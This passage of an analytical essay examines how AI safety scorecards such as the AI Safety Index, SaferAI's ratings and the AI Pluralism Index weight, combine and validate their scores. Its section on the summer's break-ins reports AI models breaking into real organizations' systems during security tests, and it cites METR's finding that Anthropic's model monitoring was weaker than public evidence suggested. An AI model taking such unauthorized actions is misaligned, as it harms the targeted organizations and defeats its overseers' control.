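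A company that publishes nothing about its safety work probably has less to show, because companies with good results have every reason to publish them. The public also shouldn't have to trust safety work that it can't see. But a company may have innocent reasons for not publishing. The sheets cite a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. They also note that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because their government deals with them through binding rules and official standards. The institute sensibly gave its reviewers a summary of those rules for each domain, but this could not replace the information that companies hadn't published.

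Reviewers in the governance domain disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade, a D-, despite a documented case of retaliation in which Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. This is probably because Alibaba had a few written whistleblowing provisions and the other three had almost none.

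Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished their safety tests of it. The institute's report recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify when their outside tests took place, and neither got that recommendation.

The current-harms domain comes closest to measuring conduct. The institute describes it as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Meta ranks fourth overall but scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in this domain. That suggests Meta ranks fourth partly because it has published more about its safety work than they have, though it may also have done more of it.

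Outcomes are not simple to compare either. On one of the domain's benchmarks, Stanford's HELM Safety, Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Alibaba Cloud got only a C- for the domain. Google's model averaged 0.87 in the same table, but that average leaves out a score of zero on a test of social bias. With the zero included, it would be about 0.70, ahead of only Mistral's. Leaving it out was probably right, because a zero on a multiple-choice test more likely means that the scoring software couldn't read the answers than that every answer was biased. However, the table doesn't explain the omission.

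Reviewers weighed real incidents heavily, and lawsuits over suicides counted against OpenAI and Google. Such cases accumulate faster for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for one with few, but the index does not adjust for the number of users. The institute says its measures probably understate the scope of harm and that readers should treat benchmark scores as a floor.

Because disclosure counts for so much, a company can raise its grade by publishing what it already does. The institute's website advises each company on how to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", and for several the first suggestion is to publish a full safety framework. That would be useful to outsiders, but it would improve safety only if the company then did something differently. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers that the scores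 don't certify how safely a model performs in use, and recommends the index for comparing how suppliers govern themselves.

### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in managing AI risks, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish, and it uses a stricter method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, each with a fixed weight. It adapts the criteria from industries with decades of experience with dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power.

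That makes 780 judgments (12 × 65), each published with a score, a supporting quotation from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. If Anthropic thinks it deserved more for its plans to detect unfamiliar risks, it can find that score and dispute it. The institute's panel gives only a few comments with its grades, so a company that gets a C- has less to dispute.

The totals were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion from whichever competitor had it:

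| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The right-hand column is a good answer to companies that call the standard unrealistic, because at least one developer has already committed to each practice in it. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can borrow from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so individual companies' percentages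 may have changed.

SaferAI also measures a clearer construct, which is how much a company has committed to and how specifically. A developer can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing, and Stelling and colleagues found such language in most frameworks. SaferAI's scoring rewards definite promises, unlike SB 53, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. Someone had to choose the 65 items and their weights, and a poor indicator distorts every company's score in the same way, whereas an expert could disregard it. Most importantly, SaferAI grades documents, and its researchers warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. They also warn that they score the presence of commitments and not their quality. A company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would do very well. The institute's panel could mark such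 a company down if the neglect became public.

The two methods partly overlap. For its safety-frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's four headings and drew on its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers assigned the grades. Agreement between the two on that domain is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be.

### The summer's break-ins

Safety grades should predict something, and events soon after the index came out allow a rough check. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's assessment, the models had been told they were in a simulation. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed break-ins by its Gemini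 model. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

Those four companies are the top four in the index. At face value, companies with better grades were more likely to have a model break into someone else's computers.

Companies that look harder and disclose more will report more incidents, so a higher count does not necessarily mean a company is more dangerous. Suppose a careful developer runs 1,000 security tests, has a break-in during 0.4% of them, and notices and reports all four. A careless developer runs 100 tests, has a break-in during 5% of them, and notices and reports only one of the five. The careless developer's break-in rate is 12.5 times as high, but the careful developer reports four times as many incidents.

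The leading companies also have the most capable models, which are better at breaking into computer systems. A weaker model might try to escape a test just as often but fail. The reviewers were also grading earlier evidence, some of it about other models. Their risk-assessment grade for Anthropic rested largely on Claude Opus 4.7, but one of the models involved in the break-ins was Claude Mythos 5. Testing the ranking properly would require knowing how many comparable tests each company ran and having the same access to all nine companies' records.

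The absolute grades were somewhat better predictors than the ranking. The reviewers had warned that even the leading companies had done too little to examine the risks of using their models internally, and had given none of them more than a D+ for existential safety. The failures at all four companies are consistent with those judgments, but the prediction isn't impressive, since anyone who had expected every company to have problems would also have been right.

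A review that METR published in October 2026 is more informative, because METR had seen material that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

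The institute's reviewers had only the public evidence and Anthropic's survey answers, so they may well have been too generous about the company's monitoring, even with a D+. The review cannot show whether Anthropic deserves first place, because it did not look at the other eight companies. If their private records are worse than their public ones by a similar amount, the ranking would stay the same, but every grade would be too high.

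## Weights, totals and rankings

Anthropic's C+ in the AI Safety Index includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The Future of Life Institute averages the index's six domain scores, so a company can make up for having no good plan to control very powerful AI by publishing more about the AI it already has. A different rule for combining the same grades would give a different total. Anyone who scores laws must also decide how much of one duty makes up for the absence of another.

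### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose a law has scores x₁, x₂, … xₖ on k indicators, with weights w₁, w₂, … wₖ that add up to 1. Common ways to combine them differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another:

| Rule | Formula | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ | Full, at a fixed rate |
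| Geometric mean (equal weights) | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ)^(1/k) | Partial; nothing makes up for a zero |
| Lowest score | min(x₁, x₂, … xₖ) | None |

Three hypothetical laws with the same average show the difference:

| Law | Disclosure | Enforcement | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Unenforceable | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

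How a scorecard should combine points depends on how the provisions work together. A company that breaks a rule can expect to pay the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is zero, the size of the fine doesn't matter, so it makes little sense to add points for the fine to points for detection. But a rule against helping with bioweapons and a rule against helping with cyberattacks prevent separate harms, so their benefits can be added. A sensible rubric might therefore multiply the score for duties by the score for enforcement for each risk, then add the results. Stanford's formula adds enforcement to everything else, so a law that nobody can enforce could get 4 out of 5.

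The lowest-score rule suits cases where one weakness makes the other strengths useless, such as a building with one unlocked door. But it gives no credit for improvements elsewhere, so a company could raise five of its six grades without raising its overall score.

The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that wealth could not fully make up for poor health or schooling. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) found that the three parts would have had similar influence on the scores under either rule. The choice of rule matters more when the parts conflict.

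A geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero. If a publisher added one point to every grade, so that an F counted as 1 instead of 0, every arithmetic mean would rise by one and the ranking would stay the same, but a ranking by geometric mean could change. An F in the AI Safety Index counts as zero because of the American grading system, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to zero safety.

### Weights and influence

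In a weighted average, the weights determine how many points on one indicator make up for a point lost on another. The Harvard rubric gives testing 25% of the safety score and audits 10%, so a law that loses one point on testing needs 2.5 more on audits to keep the same total. But publishers often choose weights by asking which indicators matter most. Some ask each expert to divide 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to the important ones. Readers then assume that an indicator with 25% of the weight has 25% of the influence on the result.

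A criterion's weight usually doesn't match its influence on the ranking, because influence also depends on how much the laws' scores on that criterion differ. If a scorecard gives all three state laws full marks for requiring a safety framework, that criterion has no effect on their order, whether its weight is 5% or 50%.

If laws with strong audit rules also tend to have strong whistleblower protection, the two indicators are correlated. They move the total in the same direction, so each seems to count for more than its weight.

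Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by asking how much the variance of the total (a measure of its spread) would shrink, on average, if everyone had the same score on that indicator. When the relationship is a straight line, the answer is the square of the correlation between the indicator and the total. They illustrate it with a university dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work:

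- If publications vary much more than the other two (a variance of 7 against 1) and nothing is correlated, publications have an influence of 0.78. Teaching and administration have 0.016 each.
- If all three vary equally but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, publications have an influence of only 0.23, against 0.66 for each of the others.

Although the dean's formula is the same at both universities, professors at the first would be right to think that only publications matter, while those at the second could complain that research hardly counts.

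Real indices have the same problem. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, applied the measure to the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and mining, and to the Good Country Index, which rates what countries contribute to the rest of the world. The table compares some stated weights from the two studies with each component's share of the total influence:

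| Index | Component | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 9% |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 24% |
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 40% | 30% |
| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 14% | 2% |

The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, but all four had about the same influence. Countries that did well on one did well on the others, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

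Publishers can't always fix this by choosing better weights. For most of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues tested, achieving the intended influence would have required some negative weights, which would lower countries' scores for doing well. When Becker and colleagues looked for the best positive weights for the Resource Governance Index, almost all the weight went to reporting practices and none to the other three components. Under those weights, South Africa fell 31 places out of 58. Becker and colleagues don't recommend adopting such weights blindly, but they think the exercise helps publishers see which components matter. Where components conflict, they suggest it may be better not to add them up.

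Low influence isn't always a fault. The duty to publish a framework could be the most valuable part of all three state laws, even though it can't affect their ranking because all three include it. Influence in this statistical sense depends on how the laws differ, but a reader may care more about what they have in common. A publisher should say whether its weights are meant to reflect the differences between the laws or what they share.

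### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter for each domain but not the exact domain score. Converting the letters back to numbers on the institute's own scale (2.3 for a C+, for example) makes it possible to try other rules:

| Company | Published score | Average of letters | Geometric mean | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
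| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | F |

The averages of the letter grades are all lower than the published scores, which suggests that the institute rounds down domain scores as well as overall scores. Companies near the bottom lose the most points from this rounding, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7.

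No set of weights can reverse the order of the top four companies, though extreme weights could produce ties. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ in risk assessment, but the institute says that OpenAI leads there, so its unrounded score must be higher. If a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, that lead is less than 0.4. Given the published totals, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment had at least 57% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. That weight would be hard to justify in an index with six domains.

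The lower ranks depend mostly on one domain. The squared correlation between the letters in a domain and the average of all six is 0.98 for information sharing, between 0.89 and 0.94 for four other domains, and only 0.67 for current harms. With nine companies these figures are rough, but they suggest that a company that does well in one domain usually does well in the rest, apart from current harms. Changing the weight of that domain, with the other five sharing the remainder equally, has these effects on the ranking by letters:

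| Weight on current harms | Effect |
|---|---|
| Below about 3% | xAI is fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai |
| Below about 11% | xAI is ahead of Z.ai |
| 17% (the institute's weight) | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Above about 36% | DeepSeek passes xAI |
| Above about 39% | Alibaba Cloud passes Meta |
| Above about 44% | Z.ai passes Meta |

Reasonable people could choose weights near either end of the range. A parent worried about chatbots and suicide might give current harms half the weight, while someone who cares only about human extinction might give them almost none. The top three would be the same either way.

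Information sharing has a sixth of the weight, but its letter grades alone nearly reproduce the whole ranking. That could mean the index mainly rewards disclosure, or just that careful companies are more open.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are nearly tied for fifth place. Z.ai leads by 0.88 to 0.87 in the published scores, but Alibaba Cloud's letter grade is as good as Z.ai's in five domains and better in governance. Z.ai's lead must therefore come from differences too small to change a letter grade. If one of four reviewers grading a domain raised a company's grade by a third of a letter, its overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or 0.0125, which is more than the published gap.

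Paruolo and colleagues suggest that publishers consider comparing competitors in pairs instead of averaging. In the simplest version, the company with the better grade in more domains wins. xAI would beat Z.ai, because it has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks and a worse one only for current harms. Z.ai has the higher average because its one win is large (C- against F). Whether one large win should outweigh two small ones is a judgment about safety that can't be derived from the grades.

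Six of the nine companies tie at F under the lowest-score rule because all six failed existential safety. The tie doesn't help a buyer choose between Meta and Mistral, but it may be the most important result in the table for someone who thinks a company shouldn't build extremely powerful AI without a plan to control it.

### Counting laws

A state can have many AI laws, so a ranking of states needs a rule for combining whole laws as well as their provisions. The formula on the Alliance for Secure AI tracker, (enacted × 3) + pending − vetoed, is a useful illustration. It counts a bill as pending once the bill has got past its first committee. Some hypothetical states would score as follows:

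| State | Enacted | Pending | Vetoed | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four narrow laws on disclosing the use of AI | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| The same four rules in a single law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One law requiring independent safety audits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Four bills past committee, nothing enacted | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No bills at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bill passed and vetoed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

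If a scorecard gives each law three points and adds them up, four narrow disclosure laws beat one audit mandate by 12 to 3, whatever the audits would achieve. Enough minor laws can outweigh any major one, and splitting one law into four quadruples its score without protecting anyone better. An average limits how far high scores on some indicators can offset low scores on others, because no indicator can earn more than full marks.

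The site doesn't give the size of its adjustments for recency and breadth. The breadth bonus might help a state with one broad law, but it doesn't apply to an audit mandate that touches none of the six consumer rights, because the tracker leaves such bills out.

The treatment of vetoes is even harder to defend. A pending bill earns a point and a vetoed one loses a point, so a veto lowers the state's score by two points. The state ends up with a lower score than if its legislature had never passed the bill, as California would if the tracker counted the vetoed SB 1047. The deduction applies to the whole state, even though a publisher might want to penalize the governor. A vetoed bill changes nothing, so zero would be a fairer score.

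The formula is more reproducible than most rubrics, since two people with the same list of bills should get the same base score. It is also a fair measure of how active a legislature has been on AI, but it misleads readers who take it to show how well a state protects people.

The site has a better tool for that, a table showing which of the six rights each leading state has covered. Splitting a law in two doesn't improve a state's result there, because a second disclosure law adds nothing once disclosure is covered. The table doesn't show how strong each protection is, but a publisher could come closer to measuring that by scoring the state's combined rules on each right.

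### How certain is a rank?

Even when people agree on the weights, small errors in the scores can change a ranking. Suppose two laws score 70 and 65, and each score has an independent coding error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error in the 5-point gap then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If nothing else is known about the laws, there is roughly a one in four chance that the lower-scoring law is actually better by the rubric's standard.

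Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, estimated this kind of uncertainty for well-known rankings of countries. They treated each indicator as an imperfect signal of an underlying quality:

indicator score = α + β × underlying quality + error.

Here α is the indicator's baseline and β is how strongly it responds to the quality. If every indicator puts the countries in the same order, the errors are probably small and the ranking is trustworthy. If the indicators disagree, many different orders could be the true one. (The model also allows for two indicators, such as literacy and school enrolment, to share an error.)

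The Human Development Index for 2007 ranked Iceland first, followed by Norway, Canada and Australia. By these estimates, none of the four had more than a 75% chance of truly belonging in the top ten, and the chance that they were the top four in exactly that order was close to zero. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking of 181 countries was just as uncertain. The 95% intervals ran from 14th to 60th place for Malaysia, from 67th to 119th for Macedonia and from 117th to 167th for Kyrgyzstan. These intervals are narrow enough to show that Malaysia did better than Kyrgyzstan, but too wide for a move of five places to mean much. The University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance* reports that the research led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty.

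This method suits companies better than laws. A company's bug bounties, outside testing and whistleblowing policy may all be signs of how seriously it takes safety, so disagreement among them could be noise. A law's provisions are the law itself, not signs of an underlying strength, so it isn't measurement error when California protects whistleblowers and New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The uncertainty in a ranking of laws comes from how coders read them and from choices that the publisher could reasonably have made differently.

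A robustness check repeats the calculation with alternatives to those choices to see which results still hold. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide written with the European Commission's research centre, describes several choices worth testing.

A scorecard that combines different measurements has to put them on a common scale. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the best case 1, the worst case 0 and the others a score in proportion. For example, the deadline for reporting a critical incident is 3 days in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, so California would get 0. If a fourth state then adopted a 60-day deadline, California's score would rise to (60 − 15) / (60 − 3), or 0.79, although its law hadn't changed. The OECD warns that extreme values can distort scores in this way.

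The treatment of missing data can also affect a ranking. The handbook gives the example of rich households that are less likely to report their income, so the missing answers differ systematically from the others. No statistical test can detect this, so the analyst has to make an assumption. A grader who gives an F to a company that publishes nothing is making one too. A publisher could calculate the total twice, first with the missing items set to zero and then with them set to the median for companies that did disclose. If a company's rank barely changes, the missing items have little effect on its result.

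Paruolo and colleagues describe a fuller check that also varies the weights and the rule for combining scores, and can include or drop individual indicators. Testing every combination of three treatments of missing data, two scales, three sets of weights and three combining rules would produce 54 rankings. The publisher could then report each law's or company's best and worst rank.

A simpler test is to drop each domain in turn and rank the companies again. With the AI Safety Index's letter grades, the top four keep their places whichever domain is dropped, and DeepSeek and Mistral stay in the bottom two. Only Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and xAI trade places. This does not test whether the reviewers' grades were right, since every version uses them.

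### The case for equal weights

Given these problems, equal weights have considerable advantages. They are simple, anyone can check them, and a publisher can't quietly raise the weight of whatever its allies do best. When indicators are strongly correlated, equal weights also produce nearly the same ranking as other weights would.

*Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance*, which rates countries on the United Nations' development goals, gives a further reason for equal weights. The goals are supposed to be indivisible, so giving some more weight than others would contradict the idea behind them. The paper also argues that unequal weights invite subjective bias.

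But equal weights for indicators don't mean equal weights for subjects. In that index, 57 of the 166 indicators concern the environment, so the environment gets 34% of the weight. *Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI)*, a study of access to public transport, rejected equal weights for this reason. A publisher who wanted to favour audits could split them into four indicators (auditor independence, frequency, publication and follow-up) and still truthfully say that every indicator counts the same.

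The Future of Life Institute avoids part of this problem by weighting its six domains equally. If all 37 indicators had counted equally, information sharing would have made up 27% of the total and existential safety 11%. Its reviewers can still weigh indicators as they like within a domain, so the equal weights apply only when the domain scores are combined.

Equal weights are a decent default only when nobody has a good argument for different ones. If a publisher says its score represents catastrophic risk, it shouldn't give a rule on labelling chatbots the same weight as a rule on testing for bioweapons just to keep the formula simple.

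### Profiles and bands

Another option is to let readers choose the weights. The OECD's Better Life Index asks people directly how much they value different parts of life, as *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes. An AI scorecard could have a slider for each domain and show which ranks change. This would work well for a policy analyst who knows what the domains mean, but less well for a voter with little time.

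A publisher can also leave out the total and show a profile, a separate score for each area, which keeps information that an average hides. Meta and Alibaba Cloud look fairly close overall, but Meta has a D+ for risk assessment and a D- for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud has an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms. A company buying a customer-service chatbot and a government worried about cyberattacks may care about different grades.

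The usual objection to publishing a profile without a total is that people will make a ranking anyway. A journalist with six columns of letter grades may count the As or look only at the first column, and the result could be worse than a total the publisher had thought through. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a total alongside a profile, as the institute does, but it does little to justify reporting the total to two decimal places.

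Bands are a good compromise. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI could share fifth place, since modest changes in the method reorder them. A company just below the edge of a band will complain, but a publisher can reduce this problem by drawing the edges at large gaps in the scores and saying how uncertain the borderline cases are.

For the three state laws, it may be enough to rank one above another only if it is at least as good on every feature. Illinois matches or beats California and New York on the framework duty, the ordinary deadline for reporting incidents, whistleblower protection and independent audits, so on paper it comes first under any positive weights. Neither California nor New York matches or beats the other on all four. If a 72-hour deadline earns full marks and a 15-day deadline earns half, California comes second when whistleblower protection has more than half the weight of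 the deadline, and New York does when it has less. A publisher with no reason to prefer either weighting should leave the two unranked.

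## Whether different scorecards agree

Careful weighting can't show that a score tracks anything outside its own rubric. One way to check is to compare the score with someone else's, which tests its convergent validity. But agreement is strong evidence only if the two scorecards are meant to measure the same thing and their errors are independent. EPIC's and R Street's scorecards are meant to measure different things.

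### Shared mistakes

Suppose two raters score how safe companies are, and each score has three parts:

score = true safety + shared error + own error.

Shared error comes from evidence that both raters rely on, such as a company's flattering account of its own tests. Own error is one rater's misreading. If the parts are unrelated to each other and have variances T, S and O, the correlation between the two raters is (T + S) / (T + S + O). Each rater's correlation with true safety is the square root of T / (T + S + O). With T = 1, the results are:

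| Shared error (S) | Own error (O) | Correlation between raters | Each rater's correlation with the truth | Correlation of their average with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The raters agree perfectly in the last row but are no more accurate than in the first. A second opinion is most useful in the first row, where the raters agree least.

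### Ratings of corporate responsibility

Investors have received conflicting ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records for decades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six firms: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so one rater's scores typically account for about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation above 0.9, probably because defaults are unmistakable and soon expose bad credit ratings, whereas no comparable event exposes a bad rating of "good governance".

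The researchers sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three sources:

- Measurement (56%): raters score the same thing differently.
- Scope (38%): raters include different things.
- Weight (6%): raters give the same things different importance.

A hypothetical case shows how such a split works. Rater A gives a company 80 for testing and 60 for its whistleblowing policy, and averages them to get 70. Rater B gives it 50 for testing, 60 for whistleblowing and 10 for privacy, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 45. Changing A's method into B's one step at a time gives:

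1. Measurement: with B's 50 for testing, A's total falls from 70 to 55.
2. Scope: with privacy added at equal weight, it falls to 40.
3. Weight: with B's weights, it rises to 45.

(A different order of steps would change the shares somewhat.)

Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between raters, so adjusting the weights would resolve little of it. The larger problem was that raters assessed the same thing, such as a company's labour practices, and came to different conclusions. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that thought well of a company overall tended to score it generously in individual categories.

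In *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?*, Chatterji and colleagues (2016) found little agreement among six raters of firms' social responsibility, even after adjusting for differences in how the raters defined it.

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested whether KLD's environmental ratings, which listed "strengths" and "concerns" separately, predicted what companies did next. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and to break environmental rules slightly more often. The strengths predicted neither. If AI ratings are similar, a company's record of incidents and broken promises will predict its future conduct better than its list of good policies, though perhaps not much better.

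### The same split for AI companies

Three ratings of AI companies differ in what they cover, how they measure it and how they weight it. One of them, the AI Pluralism Index from *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025), scores how much people affected by AI can influence the way companies build and use it.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Pluralism Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Responsible development and use | Strength of written safety commitments | Influence of affected people |
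| Evidence | Public record and a company survey | Published safety frameworks | Dated public documents and outside evaluations |
| Weights | Six equal domains, with reviewers' discretion inside each | Fixed weights on 65 criteria | Four equal pillars |

Differences in scope probably explain much of any disagreement between scorecards. Only the AI Safety Index covers military use, and only the Pluralism Index includes whether a chatbot's appeals process is available in a user's own language.

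Scorecards can differ just as sharply in how they score the same incident. The Pluralism Index doesn't penalize a company for disclosing an incident, and it gives credit if the company also publishes a proper account of what went wrong. The AI Safety Index's reviewers count serious incidents against a company. Two careful raters could therefore read the same report of a break-in and move the company's score in opposite directions. The first approach is meant to keep companies disclosing incidents, and the second is meant to make the grade reflect harm.

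A rater effect is also hard to rule out in the AI Safety Index. A company's grades in five of the six domains closely follow its average. Careful companies may be careful about everything, or reviewers who admire Anthropic's research may give its governance the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the individual reviewers' grades are confidential. They can check SaferAI's ratings for the same effect, because SaferAI publishes its reasoning on every criterion.

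### How independent are they?

Anthropic came first in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's published ratings, but the two aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's safety-frameworks domain. If SaferAI had overlooked a relevant paragraph in a framework, the institute's reviewers might never have seen it, in which case both ratings would be wrong in the same direction.

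The institute borrows in other domains too. It uses the website AI Lab Watch's record of which companies publish safety research, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped it judge whistleblowing policies. Borrowing good work is sensible, and the institute is open about it, but it means that agreement between the index and any of these groups is partly built in.

A fairer comparison would match parts of the scorecards that measure the same thing. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose about their models, so its closest match is the institute's information-sharing grade. A company could do well on disclosure and badly on existential safety without either rater being wrong.

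The institute's ranking doesn't fully agree with its previous edition either. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies may have changed, but some of the movement could come from differences in the assessment. For the July edition, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use and brought in a new reviewer, and xAI failed for the first time to answer the survey.

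### The AI Pluralism Index

Mushkani's index deserves a closer look because it takes validation more seriously than most. It gives credit only for practices that leave a public trace, such as an audit report that names the auditor and lists the findings. The four pillars are participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. The design includes three tests that other publishers could copy:

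- two people code a sample of the evidence separately, to see whether they agree;
- the scores are compared with other indices;
- the ranking is recalculated with different weights and with one pillar left out at a time.

The paper's abstract presents these checks as part of the work, but the paper reports no results for any of them, and neither does the version that Mushkani published in conference proceedings in 2026. The paper therefore offers a plan for validating the index but no evidence yet that the index passes these checks.

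Good results would also have limits. High agreement between coders would show that they find the same things in the same documents, but not whether a company follows those documents. A stable ranking would show that the weights don't matter much. The comparison with other indices is the most relevant to validity, but the paper predicts only that its transparency scores should correlate with other measures of transparency "without complete overlap". Almost any positive correlation would meet that prediction, whereas a stricter test would set a minimum correlation in advance.

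The paper gives scores from 0 to 1 for a pilot group of 12 organizations, along with each one's coverage, the share of indicators for which the coders found evidence. OpenAI came first with a score of 0.32 and coverage of about 40%. Anthropic was second with 0.20 and about 28%. The median coverage was about 18%.

These scores are averages over the indicators with evidence. The method also defines a lower bound, which counts every unknown as 0, and an upper bound, which counts every unknown as 1. If coverage is the same in all four pillars, then

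lower bound = score × coverage

upper bound = lower bound + (1 − coverage).

| Company | Score | Coverage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | 40% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | 28% | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Anthropic's range contains all of OpenAI's, so the evidence doesn't settle which is more pluralistic. Most publishers hide this uncertainty by treating silence as failure, but anyone can work it out from the index, which is to its credit.

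The coding is still ambiguous about missing evidence. The rubric gives a 0 when there is "no verifiable artifact", but the method also allows a coder to record "unknown", which drops the item from the average. A company with good evidence on two of ten indicators and none on the other eight would score 1.0 if the coder marked the eight as unknown and 0.2 if the coder marked them as zero.

Six companies appear in both this index and the AI Safety Index:

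| Company | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | AI Pluralism Index (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Meta | 1.32 | about 0.14 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | about 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.15–0.17 |

The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the companies, is 0.68 if Google DeepMind ties with Mistral and Meta ties with Alibaba Cloud on pluralism. With only six companies, shuffling them at random would produce a correlation at least that high about 8% of the time. Mistral accounts for most of the disagreement, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.87.

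Even 0.87 is not proof that either index measures safety. The two are designed to measure different things, and their evidence was gathered about eight months apart. Their most obvious similarity is that both reward publishing documents, which large American developers do more than most.

### Indices of countries

Countries have more AI rankings than companies do. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared five indices of how ready countries are for AI and found an average correlation of 0.47. With two indices of AI governance added, it fell to 0.33. The pairs varied enormously:

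- Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF): 0.93
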